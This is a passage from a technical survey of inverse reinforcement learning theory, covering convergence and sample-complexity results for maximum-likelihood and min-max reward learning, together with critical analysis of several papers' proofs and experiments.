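$$e_k\le\gamma e_{k-1}+2L_q\lVert\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\rVert,$$

where $L_q$ limits how fast the optimal Q-values change with $\theta$. Each policy step shrinks the old error by a factor of $\gamma$, and each reward step adds a new error proportional to $\alpha$. The lag therefore settles at order $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ it can be 200 times the bound on how much one reward step changes the optimal Q-values.

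Over $K$ iterations, the average squared gradient is then at most of order $1/(\alpha K)+\alpha$. Choosing $\alpha$ proportional to $K^{-1/2}$ gives a rate of $K^{-1/2}$, so reducing the average squared gradient to $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ iterations. Reducing the norm of the gradient to $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ iterations.

The theorem assumes that every policy's state distribution approaches its long-run limit at a geometric rate, and that the gradient of $r_\theta$ with respect to $\theta$ is bounded and changes smoothly. These conditions allow continuous states and many smooth nonlinear rewards. Only global optimality requires linear rewards, although Zhang and colleagues write in their 2025 paper on neural rewards that the convergence result does too.

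A more serious restriction is that the algorithm needs the exact soft Q-function of each policy. The theorem doesn't cover the version that Zeng and colleagues use in their experiments, which replaces the exact function with an estimate from a few updates of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that trains neural networks for the policy and the Q-function.

### Stationary points and maximisers

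For a linear reward, $\mathbb E[V_\theta(s_0)]$ is the maximum over policies of an affine function of $\theta$ whose constant term comes from the policy's entropy, so it is convex and $L$ is concave. Every stationary point is then a global maximum. If the true reward is in the class, a global maximum reproduces the expert's policy, and its reward equals the true reward up to potential shaping. If no nontrivial linear combination of the features is a shaping term, the weights also equal the true weights.

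A small gradient doesn't guarantee that the weights converge, though. If the driver always accelerates, the gradient is $1/(1+e^w)$, which goes to zero, in line with the theorem, but only because $w$ grows without limit.

For a nonlinear reward, a stationary point can also give the wrong policy. Suppose the reward for accelerating is $\theta/4+\sin\theta$, which satisfies the smoothness conditions. If the algorithm starts at $\theta=-5$ and takes small steps, it stops near $\theta=-4.46$, where this reward has a local maximum of $-0.15$. The learned policy accelerates 46% of the time instead of 70%.

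Zeng and colleagues tested how well the learned reward transfers. They used one trajectory of a simulated four-legged robot to learn a reward that depends only on the state, then trained a new policy with that reward on a robot with disabled legs. The new policy scored 188, compared with 320 for a policy trained with the true reward. Policies trained with rewards from other methods scored 156 (f-IRL, which matches the expert's state distribution), 130 (adversarial IRL) and −1 (IQ-Learn). The learned reward was still useful after the dynamics changed, but much less so than the true reward.

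### Counting environment samples

In *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024) replace the exact Q-function with estimates from samples. They assume finitely many states and actions, a generative model, and a linear reward whose weights' absolute values sum to at most 1. The algorithm estimates the soft Q-value of each state-action pair from simulated trajectories of random length, applies a softmax to the estimates, and then takes a gradient step on the reward. It returns the reward function averaged over $T$ rounds.

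Their main theorem concerns the expert's shortfall under this average reward, measured with the entropy bonus. In expectation, it is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{real}}+O(\gamma^H)+O(1/\sqrt T),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ is the shortfall under the best reward in the class and $H$ is the length of the demonstrations. According to Renard and colleagues, an excess shortfall of $\epsilon$ therefore takes an expected $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ samples from the environment.

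The theorem requires enough exploration that, for some constant $\vartheta$ and in every round, the soft-optimal policy visits no state more than $\vartheta$ times as often as the current policy does. If the reward stayed fixed, each policy step would then multiply the policy's shortfall by at most $1-1/\vartheta$. A starting distribution that covers every state ensures that such a constant exists, but it can be large. With 10,000 equally likely starting states and $\gamma=0.99$, the guarantee is only that $\vartheta$ is at most a million.

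The sample count doesn't include all the simulation the method needs. Each round estimates the Q-value of every state-action pair, which takes 30,000 sets of simulated trajectories for 10,000 states and three actions. The method therefore can't run in a continuous space. The count is also based on a fixed number of trajectories per pair, although running more rounds doesn't reduce the noise in the Q-values.

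Suppose there is one state with two actions and no reward, so the uniform policy is optimal. At $\gamma=0.99$, two simulated trajectories differ in length by about 100 steps on average, and each step adds an entropy bonus of 0.69. With one trajectory per action, the softmax typically puts almost all the probability on the action with the longer trajectory. Increasing the number of trajectories per state-action pair in proportion to $1/\epsilon$ would fix the argument, but the total would then be of order $1/\epsilon^3$. Renard and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need large batches.

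The bound also wrongly omits any term for the number of demonstrations. If the learner sees one decision by the driver who accelerates 70% of the time, there is a 30% chance that she brakes. If she does, the estimate goes to $w=-1$, the lowest value allowed, and her shortfall under that estimate is 0.40 however many rounds follow. The proof bounds the error in the expert's average features for a fixed weight vector, but the algorithm's weights depend on the same demonstrations. A bound that holds for all weights at once would add a term of order $\sqrt{\log k/N}/(1-\gamma)$ for $k$ features and $N$ demonstrations, as in Syed and Schapire's analysis.

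A corollary gives policy convergence. The expert's shortfall equals $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average KL divergence between her policy and the soft-optimal policy for the learned reward. If the expert visits every state with at least some fixed frequency, a small shortfall implies that the two policies are close in every state, with a stated sample requirement of $1/\epsilon^4$. This visitation condition fails in most continuous problems, where any single state has probability zero.

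### Learning from a fixed dataset

Zeng, Li and colleagues extended the likelihood approach to offline data in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023). The learner has expert demonstrations and a separate log of transitions, and first fits a model $\hat P$ of the environment to the log. It then maximises the same likelihood, but with $\pi_\theta$ soft-optimal in $\hat P$ for the reward $r_\theta+U$, where $U$ penalises state-action pairs for which the model's predictions are uncertain.

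The values no longer cancel exactly, because the expert's next states come from the true law $P$ and the Bellman equation uses $\hat P$. The leftover term is

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^E}\Big[\sum_{s'}V_\theta(s')\big(\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

The algorithm ignores this term and maximises the rest. Only pairs that the expert visits contribute to the error, so the log has to cover only those pairs. For a finite problem with $|\Omega|$ such pairs in $|S^E|$ states, the reward that maximises the simplified objective has a likelihood within $\epsilon$ of the best if the log contains on the order of

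$$\frac{|\Omega||S^E|}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{|\Omega|}{\delta}$$

transitions, spread evenly over the pairs.

This condition is weaker than covering the whole state-action space, but by less than it seems. A soft-optimal expert eventually visits every pair that any policy can reach, so if the expert fits the model, $\Omega$ contains all of those pairs. The theorem also gives no finite sample size for a continuous space, and its sample size includes only transitions because it assumes that the average over the expert's demonstrations is known exactly.

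The single-loop algorithm again reaches a stationary point at rate $K^{-1/2}$, plus a term for errors in the Q-function. For linear rewards, the simplified objective is concave because, as before, the penalty and the fitted model don't depend on $\theta$, so every stationary point is a global maximum. Zeng and colleagues prove this result through a saddle-point argument and incorrectly say that the objective is not concave.

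A small likelihood gap implies that $\pi_\theta$ is close to the expert's policy, but the penalty can distort the reward. Suppose braking carries a penalty of 1 because the model's predictions about it are uncertain. The driver who accelerates 70% of the time then gets a learned reward of $-0.15$ for accelerating, instead of 0.85. The likelihood is still at its maximum, but without the penalty this reward makes braking more likely than accelerating. More data may not remove the distortion. One example of a penalty that Zeng and colleagues give is the model's predicted variance, which doesn't vanish if the transitions really are random.

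### Wide neural networks

Zhang and colleagues aimed to remove both the exact Q-function and the restriction to linear rewards. Their states are continuous and their actions finite. A known map turns each state-action pair into a vector $x$ of length 1, and two-layer networks of width $m$ represent the reward and the Q-function:

$$\hat r(x;\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m b_j\max(0,\theta_j\cdot x).$$

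The signs $b_j$ and the vectors $\theta_j$ start at random values, and training changes only the $\theta_j$. The weights of the Q-network must stay within distance $B$ of their starting values.

The theory relies on overparameterisation, which means using far more neurons than needed to fit the data. Each neuron is either on or off for a given input, and if none switches, the output is linear in the weights. In a very wide network, many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output while few neurons switch. The hope is that the concavity of the linear case then carries over.

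Zhang and colleagues analyse two algorithms. Algorithm 2 runs $k+2$ steps of Q-learning before reward update $k$. Algorithm 3 runs only one. The theorems bound the average squared gradient by a term of order $K^{-1/4}$ for Algorithm 2 or $K^{-1/8}$ for Algorithm 3, plus a width error of order

$$B^{3/2}m^{-1/2}+B^{5/4}m^{-1/4}.$$

For the policy's lag behind the soft-optimal one, the bounds have the same form.

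Zhang and colleagues' figure of $\epsilon^{-8}$ steps follows from setting $K^{-1/8}=\epsilon$, so $\epsilon$ is the size of the squared gradient. At $\epsilon=0.1$, Algorithm 3 needs on the order of 100 million steps. To bring the gradient itself down to 0.1, it needs on the order of $10^{16}$. Algorithm 2 needs about 10,000 reward updates for $\epsilon=0.1$, with about 50 million Q-learning steps in total. According to these bounds, Algorithm 3's single loop doesn't reduce the order of the number of Q-learning steps, and it requires far more reward updates.

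The theorems assume that the data cover the important actions. For some constant $\nu'>0$, the log-sum-exps of two Q-functions must differ in mean square by at most $1/(\gamma+\nu')$ times as much as the Q-functions do at the sampled state-action pairs. This condition fails if the Q-functions differ only at an action that both rank far above the rest and the learner samples that action a third of the time. The log-sum-exps then differ by almost as much as the Q-functions do at that action, but the mean-square difference between the Q-functions at the sampled pairs is only a third of their squared difference at that action.

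The proof for Algorithm 3 contains an error. Let $W_k$ be the Q-network's weights and $W^*$ their target. The proof uses the inequality

$$\lVert W_k-W^*\rVert^2-\lVert W_{k+1}-W^*\rVert^2\le\lVert W_k-W_{k+1}\rVert^2,$$

which is false in general. If the distance to the target falls from 3 to 2 along a straight line, the left side is 5 and the right side is 1. For a fixed target, summing the left side over all steps would give the same rate without this inequality. But the target moves with every reward update, and the proof doesn't account for that movement.

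The step sizes make this worse. Zhang and colleagues explain that a single-loop method needs the Q-function to learn faster than the reward changes, but they choose a smaller step size for the Q-function, $K^{-3/4}$, than for the reward, $K^{-1/8}$. When $K$ is 100 million, these are 0.000001 and 0.1, ignoring constants.

### Bounds that every reward satisfies

The factor $1/m$ in the network causes a more basic problem. With this factor, the gradient of $\hat r$ with respect to all the weights has length at most $1/\sqrt m$. The likelihood gradient is a difference between two discounted sums of such gradients, so at every $\theta$

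$$\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2\le\frac{4}{m(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For a wide enough network, any reward parameters satisfy the theorems' bound, including the random starting values. This follows from Zhang and colleagues' bound on the size of a reward update, which falls like $1/m$ as the width $m$ grows, faster than the width error the theorems allow. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $m=10^8$, the squared gradient is at most 0.0004 everywhere, while $m^{-1/4}$ is 0.01.

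The range of functions the network can represent also shrinks as its width $m$ grows. Moving the weights by a total distance $B$ changes the output by at most $B/\sqrt m$, which is 0.01 for $B=10$ and a million neurons. To keep the range fixed, $B$ would have to grow in proportion to $\sqrt m$, but then the width error would grow like $m^{3/8}$. If $B$ stays fixed, the networks can represent only near-zero rewards and near-constant Q-functions in the large-$m$ limit, and the learner acts almost uniformly at random.

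The same problem affects the theorem on approximate concavity, which states that for a fixed policy the saddle-point objective is concave in $\theta$ up to an error of order $m^{-1/2}$. Within any fixed radius, the objective itself varies by only that order, so any objective this flat would satisfy the theorem. The proof bounds the difference between the network's gradient and that of its linear approximation by the sum of their largest possible sizes, so it doesn't use the linear behaviour of wide networks either.

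Zhang and colleagues may have intended the factor $1/\sqrt m$, which is usual in this theory. They use it in their appendix to define the linearised reward and the class of Q-functions. But they use $1/m$ in the main definitions and in a bound on the gradients, and in an appendix remark they attribute a difference from an earlier paper's width error to the choice of parametrisation.

With $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, the weights can change the output by up to $B$ at any width, and the gradient need not be small. The theorems would then be nontrivial, but their proofs would fail because the step that adds two gradient sizes would give a constant error instead of one of order $m^{-1/2}$. A correct proof would have to bound how many neurons switch during training. This may be possible, but it could require an enormous width, as in the neural-network theorem for adversarial imitation.

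### The claim to recover the true reward

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their algorithm can "recover the ground truth reward estimator". The support for this is Corollary 1, which compares the true parameter $\theta^*$ with the maximiser $\tilde\theta$ of the sample likelihood. It states that $L(\theta^*)-L(\tilde\theta)\le\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of demonstrations is at least

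$$\frac{2}{\epsilon^2m^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac2\delta.$$

This number falls as the network gets wider. For $\epsilon=0.1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 738 demonstrations at width 100, 8 at width 1,000, and less than one at width 10,000, even though no method can learn a driver's preferences without demonstrations. The factor $m^2$ comes from assuming that each trajectory's contribution to the likelihood has a range of order $1/m$, which the paper doesn't justify.

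The proof also applies Hoeffding's inequality at $\tilde\theta$, although that inequality requires a parameter chosen independently of the data. A maximiser depends on the data and can fit accidents in the sample. For example, if the driver who accelerates 70% of the time makes five decisions, there is a 17% chance that she accelerates every time. If $w$ can be at most 5, the maximum-likelihood estimate is then $w=5$. Its average log-likelihood is $-0.007$ on the sample, but $-1.5$ in expectation, compared with $-0.61$ for the best reward. A valid proof needs a bound that holds for all parameters at once, and such a bound depends on the size of the reward class.

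Even a correct version of the corollary would not prove that the algorithm recovers the reward. A likelihood gap of zero means only that the learned reward reproduces the expert's policy in the original environment. The original and shaped rewards in the two-state example both do this, so they have the same likelihood.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the maximiser is unique because the objective is approximately concave, but a concave function can have more than one maximiser. Shaping terms create directions in which the objective is flat, and overparameterisation adds more because many combinations of weights give almost the same function. Zhang and colleagues also cite their assumption about Q-functions, but it places no condition on the reward.

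The corollary assumes that the true reward of one action is known. If this means one action in every state, the assumption could determine the reward, as an earlier section explained. However, the proof never uses the assumption, and the algorithm doesn't force the learned reward to match the known values.

### What the experiments measure

The experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with one expert trajectory per task. Zhang and colleagues report the average return over three random seeds, rounded to whole numbers in the table.

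| Task | Cloning | GAIL | f-IRL | IQ-Learn | Zhang and colleagues | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 21 | 2,758 | 2,994 | 3,546 | 3,263 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 3,255 | 4,650 | 5,043 | 5,075 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,023 | 4,483 | 5,134 | 5,182 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,108 | 4,854 | 4,363 | 4,920 | 5,926 |

The method comes first on three of the four tasks, but its lead over the next-best method is small compared with the variation between seeds. On Half-Cheetah it leads by 31 points, with a reported spread of 250. Zhang and colleagues took some of the IQ-Learn figures from its original paper because they could not reproduce them.

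These results are good evidence that the method imitates well from very little data. They don't test reward recovery, because the table reports only return in the environment where the expert acted, and a shaped reward can produce the same return there. A test with changed dynamics, like the one in the 2022 paper, would have been more informative.

The experiments also differ from the setting of the theorems. The actions are continuous, the reward network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and SAC trains the policy for ten episodes between reward updates. Good returns are therefore not evidence for or against the theory of very wide networks.

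### Later results for neural rewards

Papers published after March 2025 make more modest claims about jointly training a neural reward and a policy. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that its reward updates approach a stationary point in an averaged sense, and calls this the strongest guarantee available without assuming convexity. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), an offline maximum-likelihood method, assumes that the demonstrations uniquely determine the best reward parameter, up to symmetry.

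There is another way to get from a stationary point to a global optimum. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. For a loss $\ell$ with minimum $\ell^*$, it requires

$$\tfrac12\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta)\rVert^2\ge c\,\big(\ell(\theta)-\ell^*\big)$$

for some $c>0$. A small gradient then implies a nearly minimal loss, even if the loss is not convex. Under their assumptions, the condition holds on the sample for an objective that combines the likelihood with the error in the Bellman equation.

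Neural networks satisfy this condition only in special cases. Kang explains that wide, smooth networks do so when their weights barely move, provided that the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products between the network's gradients at different data points, stay positive. The smallest eigenvalue measures how strongly a change in the weights can correct the hardest combination of errors. With the factor $1/m$ in Zhang and colleagues' network, every entry of this matrix has magnitude at most $1/m$, so the constant $c$ obtained in this way would go to zero as the width grows, and a small gradient would give an increasingly weak bound on the loss.

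The condition concerns optimisation, so it doesn't remove the shaping ambiguity or the error from a finite sample. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) avoids joint training by estimating the expert's policy first. It bounds the error of a normalised reward without relying on a particular network architecture.

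## How many demonstrations a linear reward needs

If the reward is linear in known features and the learner can plan exactly, every stationary point of the population objective from the last section is a global maximum. The remaining error comes from having only $n$ demonstrations. In 2026 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bounded this error for continuous states and actions, and their bound shrinks much faster than earlier ones as $n$ grows.

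### Earlier rates

In Syed and Schapire's analysis, a performance gap of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations, so the gap shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. Bounds on the policy or the reward then lost another square root. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study finite problems with an entropy bonus. They use $d$ features of size at most 1 and multiply returns by $1-\gamma$. A gap of at most $\epsilon$ then takes

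$$n\ge\frac{32}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

sufficiently long demonstrations. At the states the expert visits, the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities add up to at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda}$ on average. For 15 features, $\lambda=1$, $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 82,000 demonstrations guarantee a distance of at most 0.32. A tenth of that distance takes 10,000 times as many.

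*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly bounds the squared distance between the true and learned rewards, ignoring potential shaping, by a constant times the expert's shortfall under the learned reward. The constant grows exponentially as the expert becomes more deterministic. With $\gamma=0.9$, rewards of size up to 1 and $\lambda=1$, one of its factors is $e^{20}$, about 485 million. The proof also assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some fixed frequency, which is impossible when the states form a continuum.

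The 2026 theorem gives a squared error of order $1/n$ without this assumption. Halving the reward error then takes 4 times as many demonstrations, rather than 16 times as many.

### From returns to likelihoods

The new analysis uses a horizon of $T$ steps and no discounting. The states and actions can form any Borel space, which includes finite sets, intervals and ordinary Euclidean space. The reward is $r_\theta=\theta\cdot\phi_t(s,a)$ with $d$ known features. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the sum of the features along a trajectory $\tau$, $\mu_E$ its average under the expert, and $\hat\mu_E$ its average over the $n$ demonstrations. Let $J^*(\theta)$ be the largest entropy-regularised return that any policy can achieve. The learner minimises the min-max loss,

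$$\hat L(\theta)=J^*(\theta)-\theta\cdot\hat\mu_E,$$

whose name reflects that $J^*$ is itself a maximum over policies. The population loss $L$ has $\mu_E$ in place of $\hat\mu_E$.

To relate this loss to the likelihood, let $V_t$ be the soft value function at step $t$. As in the last section, $\lambda\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the reward plus the expected next value minus $V_t(s_t)$. The next state may turn out better or worse than expected. Call the difference luck, $\delta_t=V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-\mathbb E[V_{t+1}(s')\mid s_t,a_t]$, and let $\delta_0=V_1(s_1)-J^*(\theta)$ be the luck of the starting state. After adding up all $T$ steps, the values cancel in pairs, which leaves

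$$-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^T\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)=J^*(\theta)-\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\delta_t.$$

Luck has mean zero whatever policy the expert follows, so in the population the min-max loss equals $\lambda$ times the negative log-likelihood. On recorded data, the two also agree if the starting state and all transitions are deterministic. If only the starting state is random, the likelihood corresponds to the min-max loss with the recorded starting states in place of the true starting distribution. If transitions are random, the two usually differ.

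Behavioural cloning is a special case of the min-max method. If the reward has the form $\lambda\log\pi$, the value function is zero, so there is no luck. Minimising the min-max loss over such rewards therefore selects the policy $\pi$ with the highest likelihood, even when transitions are random.

### Why the likelihood can lose convexity

$J^*$ is convex in $\theta$, as the last section showed, and so is the min-max loss. The likelihood also contains the luck terms, which need not be convex.

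Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two decisions and $\lambda=1$. The expert starts in state $x$. Action $a$ leads to state $y$, and action $b$ leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. At the second decision, $a$ earns $\theta_x$ in state $x$ and $\theta_y$ in state $y$. Every other choice earns zero. In the only demonstration, the expert chooses $b$, arrives in $y$ and chooses $a$. Her luck is $\tfrac12(V_2(y)-V_2(x))$.

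| $(\theta_x,\theta_y)$ | Min-max loss | Luck | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,4)$ | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| $(-1,3)$ | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| $(-4,2)$ | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The middle row is the midpoint of the other two, but the negative log-likelihood is higher there than at either end, which is impossible for a convex function. The term $-\tfrac12V_2(x)$ causes this because it is concave in $\theta_x$. It comes from $x$, a state the expert could have reached but didn't. In a large sample, demonstrations that reach $x$ contribute the opposite term.

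### Curvature as information

The Hessian $\mathsf H(\theta)$ is the $d\times d$ matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The data enter the min-max loss only through a linear term, so the sample and population losses have the same Hessian. To compute it, let $A_t(s,a)$ be the feature advantage, which is the expected sum of future features after taking action $a$, minus the same sum when $\pi_\theta$ picks the action. Then for any direction $v$,

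$$v^\top\mathsf H(\theta)\,v=\frac1\lambda\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\big[(v\cdot A_t(s_t,a_t))^2\big].$$

The curvature along $v$ is large if the agent's choices strongly affect the total of $v\cdot\phi$. The Hessian is also $\lambda$ times the Fisher information, which measures how much the distribution of the data changes with a parameter.

The curvature is zero in exactly the directions that behaviour can't reveal. These directions form the kernel of the Hessian, and this kernel is the same at every $\theta$. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses the uniform policy, which is soft-optimal for the zero reward, to find the identifiable directions before collecting any demonstrations.

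The new theorem measures the error of an estimate $\hat\theta$ in the Hessian norm,

$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert_{\mathsf H}^2=(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top\mathsf H\,(\hat\theta-\theta),$$

which gives each direction a weight equal to its curvature.

### One decision with two actions

The driver who makes a single decision and earns $w$ for accelerating and 0 for braking shows what this norm hides. She accelerates with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w/\lambda})$. If she does so in $k$ of $n$ demonstrations, the sample loss is

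$$\hat L(w)=\lambda\log\big(1+e^{w/\lambda}\big)-\frac{wk}{n}.$$

This is logistic regression with a constant as the only input, and the best fit has $p=k/n$. The second derivative is $p(1-p)/\lambda$.

For large $n$, the variance of the estimated weight is about $\lambda^2/(n\,p(1-p))$. Multiplying by the Hessian gives $\lambda/n$, so the expected squared error in the Hessian norm is the same for every driver. The error in $w$ varies widely between drivers, as the following values for $\lambda=1$ show.

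| True $w$ | Probability of accelerating | Hessian | Demonstrations for a typical error of 0.1 in $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.21 | 480 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

The Hessian shrinks roughly like $e^{-w}$. The driver with $w=10$ has a 96% chance of never braking in 1,000 demonstrations. If the driver never brakes, the estimate is the largest weight the learner allows, say 20. The error in the weight is then 10, but the squared error in the Hessian norm is only 0.0045.

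This error is harmless as long as nothing changes, because with either weight she would accelerate more than 99.99% of the time. But suppose the pedal becomes faulty and the car accelerates only one time in ten when she presses it. Pressing the pedal is now worth $0.1w$ more than braking, so she presses it 73% of the time, while the estimate of 20 predicts 88%.

### The fast-rate theorem

Let $\theta_\star$ minimise the population loss over all parameters of length at most $B_\theta$. If the expert is soft-optimal for a reward in this class, $\theta_\star$ is her own parameter. Otherwise it is the parameter whose policy is closest to hers in KL divergence over trajectories. The theorem assumes that $\phi(\tau)$ has length at most $B$ and that $\mathsf H_\star=\mathsf H(\theta_\star)$ has a smallest eigenvalue $h>0$. With $\Sigma_E$ for the covariance matrix of $\phi(\tau)$ under the expert,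 the effective dimension

$$d_\star=\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_E\mathsf H_\star^{-1}\big)$$

compares the noise in the demonstrations with the curvature. Leaving out numerical constants, the minimiser $\hat\theta$ of the sample loss satisfies

$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta_\star\rVert_{\mathsf H_\star}^2\lesssim\frac{d_\star\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac{B^2\log^2(1/\delta)}{h\,n^2}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

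$$n\gtrsim\frac{A}{\lambda h}\,\log\frac1\delta\;\max\Big\{\frac{A\,d_\star}{\lambda},\,B\Big\}.$$

Here $A$ bounds the length of the feature advantages summed along any trajectory. $A$ is at most $2B$ if transitions are deterministic and $2TB$ in general. Over 20 steps, random transitions can therefore raise the first part of this requirement by a factor of 400, in addition to any increase in $d_\star$.

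The theorem also bounds the difference in behaviour between $\pi_{\hat\theta}$ and $\pi_{\theta_\star}$. The squared Hellinger distance and the KL divergence (in either direction) between their trajectory distributions are of the same order as the squared parameter error divided by $\lambda$. The two policies therefore behave similarly in the expert's environment when the error in the Hessian norm is small.

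If the expert fits the model and transitions are deterministic, $d_\star=\lambda d$, so the squared Hellinger distance is of order $d/n$. Log-loss cloning has the same rate for a policy class with $d$ parameters. Reward learning therefore needs fewer demonstrations than cloning when a simple reward generates a policy that is hard to parametrise directly.

Under the sample-size condition, a nearly deterministic expert requires many more demonstrations. For the one-decision driver, $A$ and $B$ can both be 1. With $\delta=0.05$, the constants in the proof require about 350 demonstrations for $w=0.85$ and 1.6 million for $w=10$. Rarely visited states have a similar effect. The theorem doesn't require the expert to visit every state equally often, but $h$ is tiny if some feature is non-zero only on the hard shoulder and she almost never goes there.

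### Why the squared error shrinks like $1/n$

If the loss were exactly quadratic and its minimum lay inside the allowed set, the estimation error would be $\hat\theta-\theta_\star=\mathsf H_\star^{-1}(\hat\mu_E-\mu_E)$. Its squared Hessian norm would be

$$(\hat\mu_E-\mu_E)^\top\mathsf H_\star^{-1}(\hat\mu_E-\mu_E),$$

which averages exactly $d_\star/n$, since the covariance of $\hat\mu_E$ is $\Sigma_E/n$. The slower bounds multiply the noise in $\hat\mu_E$ by the size of the whole parameter set, which gives a loss gap of order $n^{-1/2}$. Curvature gives a better bound because the noise moves the minimiser only by order $n^{-1/2}$, and near its minimum the loss grows with the square of that distance.

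The actual loss isn't quadratic, so the proof has to limit how quickly its curvature changes. It does this with pseudo-self-concordance, which means that the third derivative is at most a constant, here $A/\lambda$, times the second. Moving $\theta$ by a distance $s$ then changes the curvature in any direction by a factor of at most $e^{As/\lambda}$. In the driver's case with $\lambda=1$, the curvature is $p(1-p)$ and its derivative is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which is never larger than the curvature in absolute value.

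The curvature stays within a factor of $e$ of $\mathsf H_\star$ inside an ellipsoid around $\theta_\star$ of radius $\lambda\sqrt h/A$ in the Hessian norm, so the quadratic argument holds there up to constants. The sample-size condition keeps the noise too small to push the estimate out of the ellipsoid. Another version of the theorem needs no such condition, but its squared-error bound can be larger by a factor of up to $(1+2AB_\theta/\lambda)^2$. This factor is about 1,700 if the driver's weight can be as large as 20.

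The proof adapts an approach to general loss minimisation from *Finite-sample analysis of M-estimators using self-concordance* (Ostrovskii and Bach, 2018). *Confidence Sets under Generalized Self-Concordance* (Liu and Harchaoui, 2023) extends that approach and proves that, under its assumptions and with enough data, the effective dimension computed from the sample is within a bounded factor of the true one. A learner may therefore be able to estimate $d_\star$ instead of relying on the crude bound $B^2/h$.

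### No estimator has a better rate

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound. Take any parameter with an invertible Hessian and any neighbourhood around it, however small. For large enough $n$ and every estimator, the neighbourhood contains an expert parameter for which

$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^E\rVert_{\mathsf H(\theta^E)}^2\ge c\,\frac{\lambda d}{n}$$

with probability at least one half. The proof places at least $8^d$ parameters within a distance of order $\sqrt{\lambda d/n}$ of the chosen point. Their policies are so similar that $n$ demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which one produced the data.

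This lower bound matches the upper bound up to constants and logarithmic factors when the expert is well-specified and transitions are deterministic. The proof gives a constant $c$ of only about 0.00014, but in this case classical large-sample theory gives a mean squared error of $\lambda d/n$, with a constant of 1.

### The cost of luck

With random transitions, the upper and lower bounds can differ. Applying the return decomposition to the features instead of the reward splits $\phi(\tau)-\mu_E$ into a sum of feature advantages and a sum of luck terms, all uncorrelated. The covariance of the features is then the sum of a part from the expert's choices and a part $\Sigma_{\text{luck}}$ from the environment. If the expert fits the model, the first part is exactly $\lambda\mathsf H_\star$, so

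$$d_\star=\lambda d+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{luck}}\mathsf H_\star^{-1}\big).$$

Suppose that after the driver's decision, the other car leaves more room or less, with equal probability whatever she did. This adds $+1$ or $-1$ to the feature that also records her acceleration. For the driver who accelerates 70% of the time, the variance of the total feature rises from 0.21 to 1.21, while the Hessian stays at 0.21. With $\lambda=1$, $d_\star$ rises from 1 to 5.8, and the min-max method needs about 5.8 times as many demonstrations for the same accuracy. The likelihood depends only on her action probabilities, so the other car does not affect it.

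The min-max loss is therefore easier to minimise but can use the data less efficiently. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the exact maximiser of the likelihood has a squared Hellinger error of order $d/n$, up to logarithms, with no minimum sample size. But if the expert doesn't fit the model, this bound includes the largest log-ratio between the expert's trajectory density and that of the policy for $\theta_\star$, which can be infinite. Finding the maximiser may also be hard because the likelihood isn't concave. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any estimator is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable under random transitions, even for finite problems.

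When the expert fits the model and the sample is very large, Le Cam's one-step estimator seems to match the accuracy of maximum likelihood to first order without searching a nonconvex function. It would start from the min-max estimate and take one step along the gradient of the log-likelihood, scaled by the inverse Fisher information. One step is enough because the min-max estimate is already within order $n^{-1/2}$ of the truth. Both stages are computable in a finite problem with a known transition law. But the standard theory does not establish how large $n$ has to be, so a finite-sample guarantee is still missing.

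### Choosing where to watch the expert

If the learner can change the environment, it can look for one with more curvature. The faulty pedal happens to increase the curvature. For the driver with $w=10$, the Hessian in the faulty car is 0.0020, about 43 times its value in the ordinary car, so estimating her weight to within 0.1 takes about 51,000 demonstrations instead of 2.2 million.

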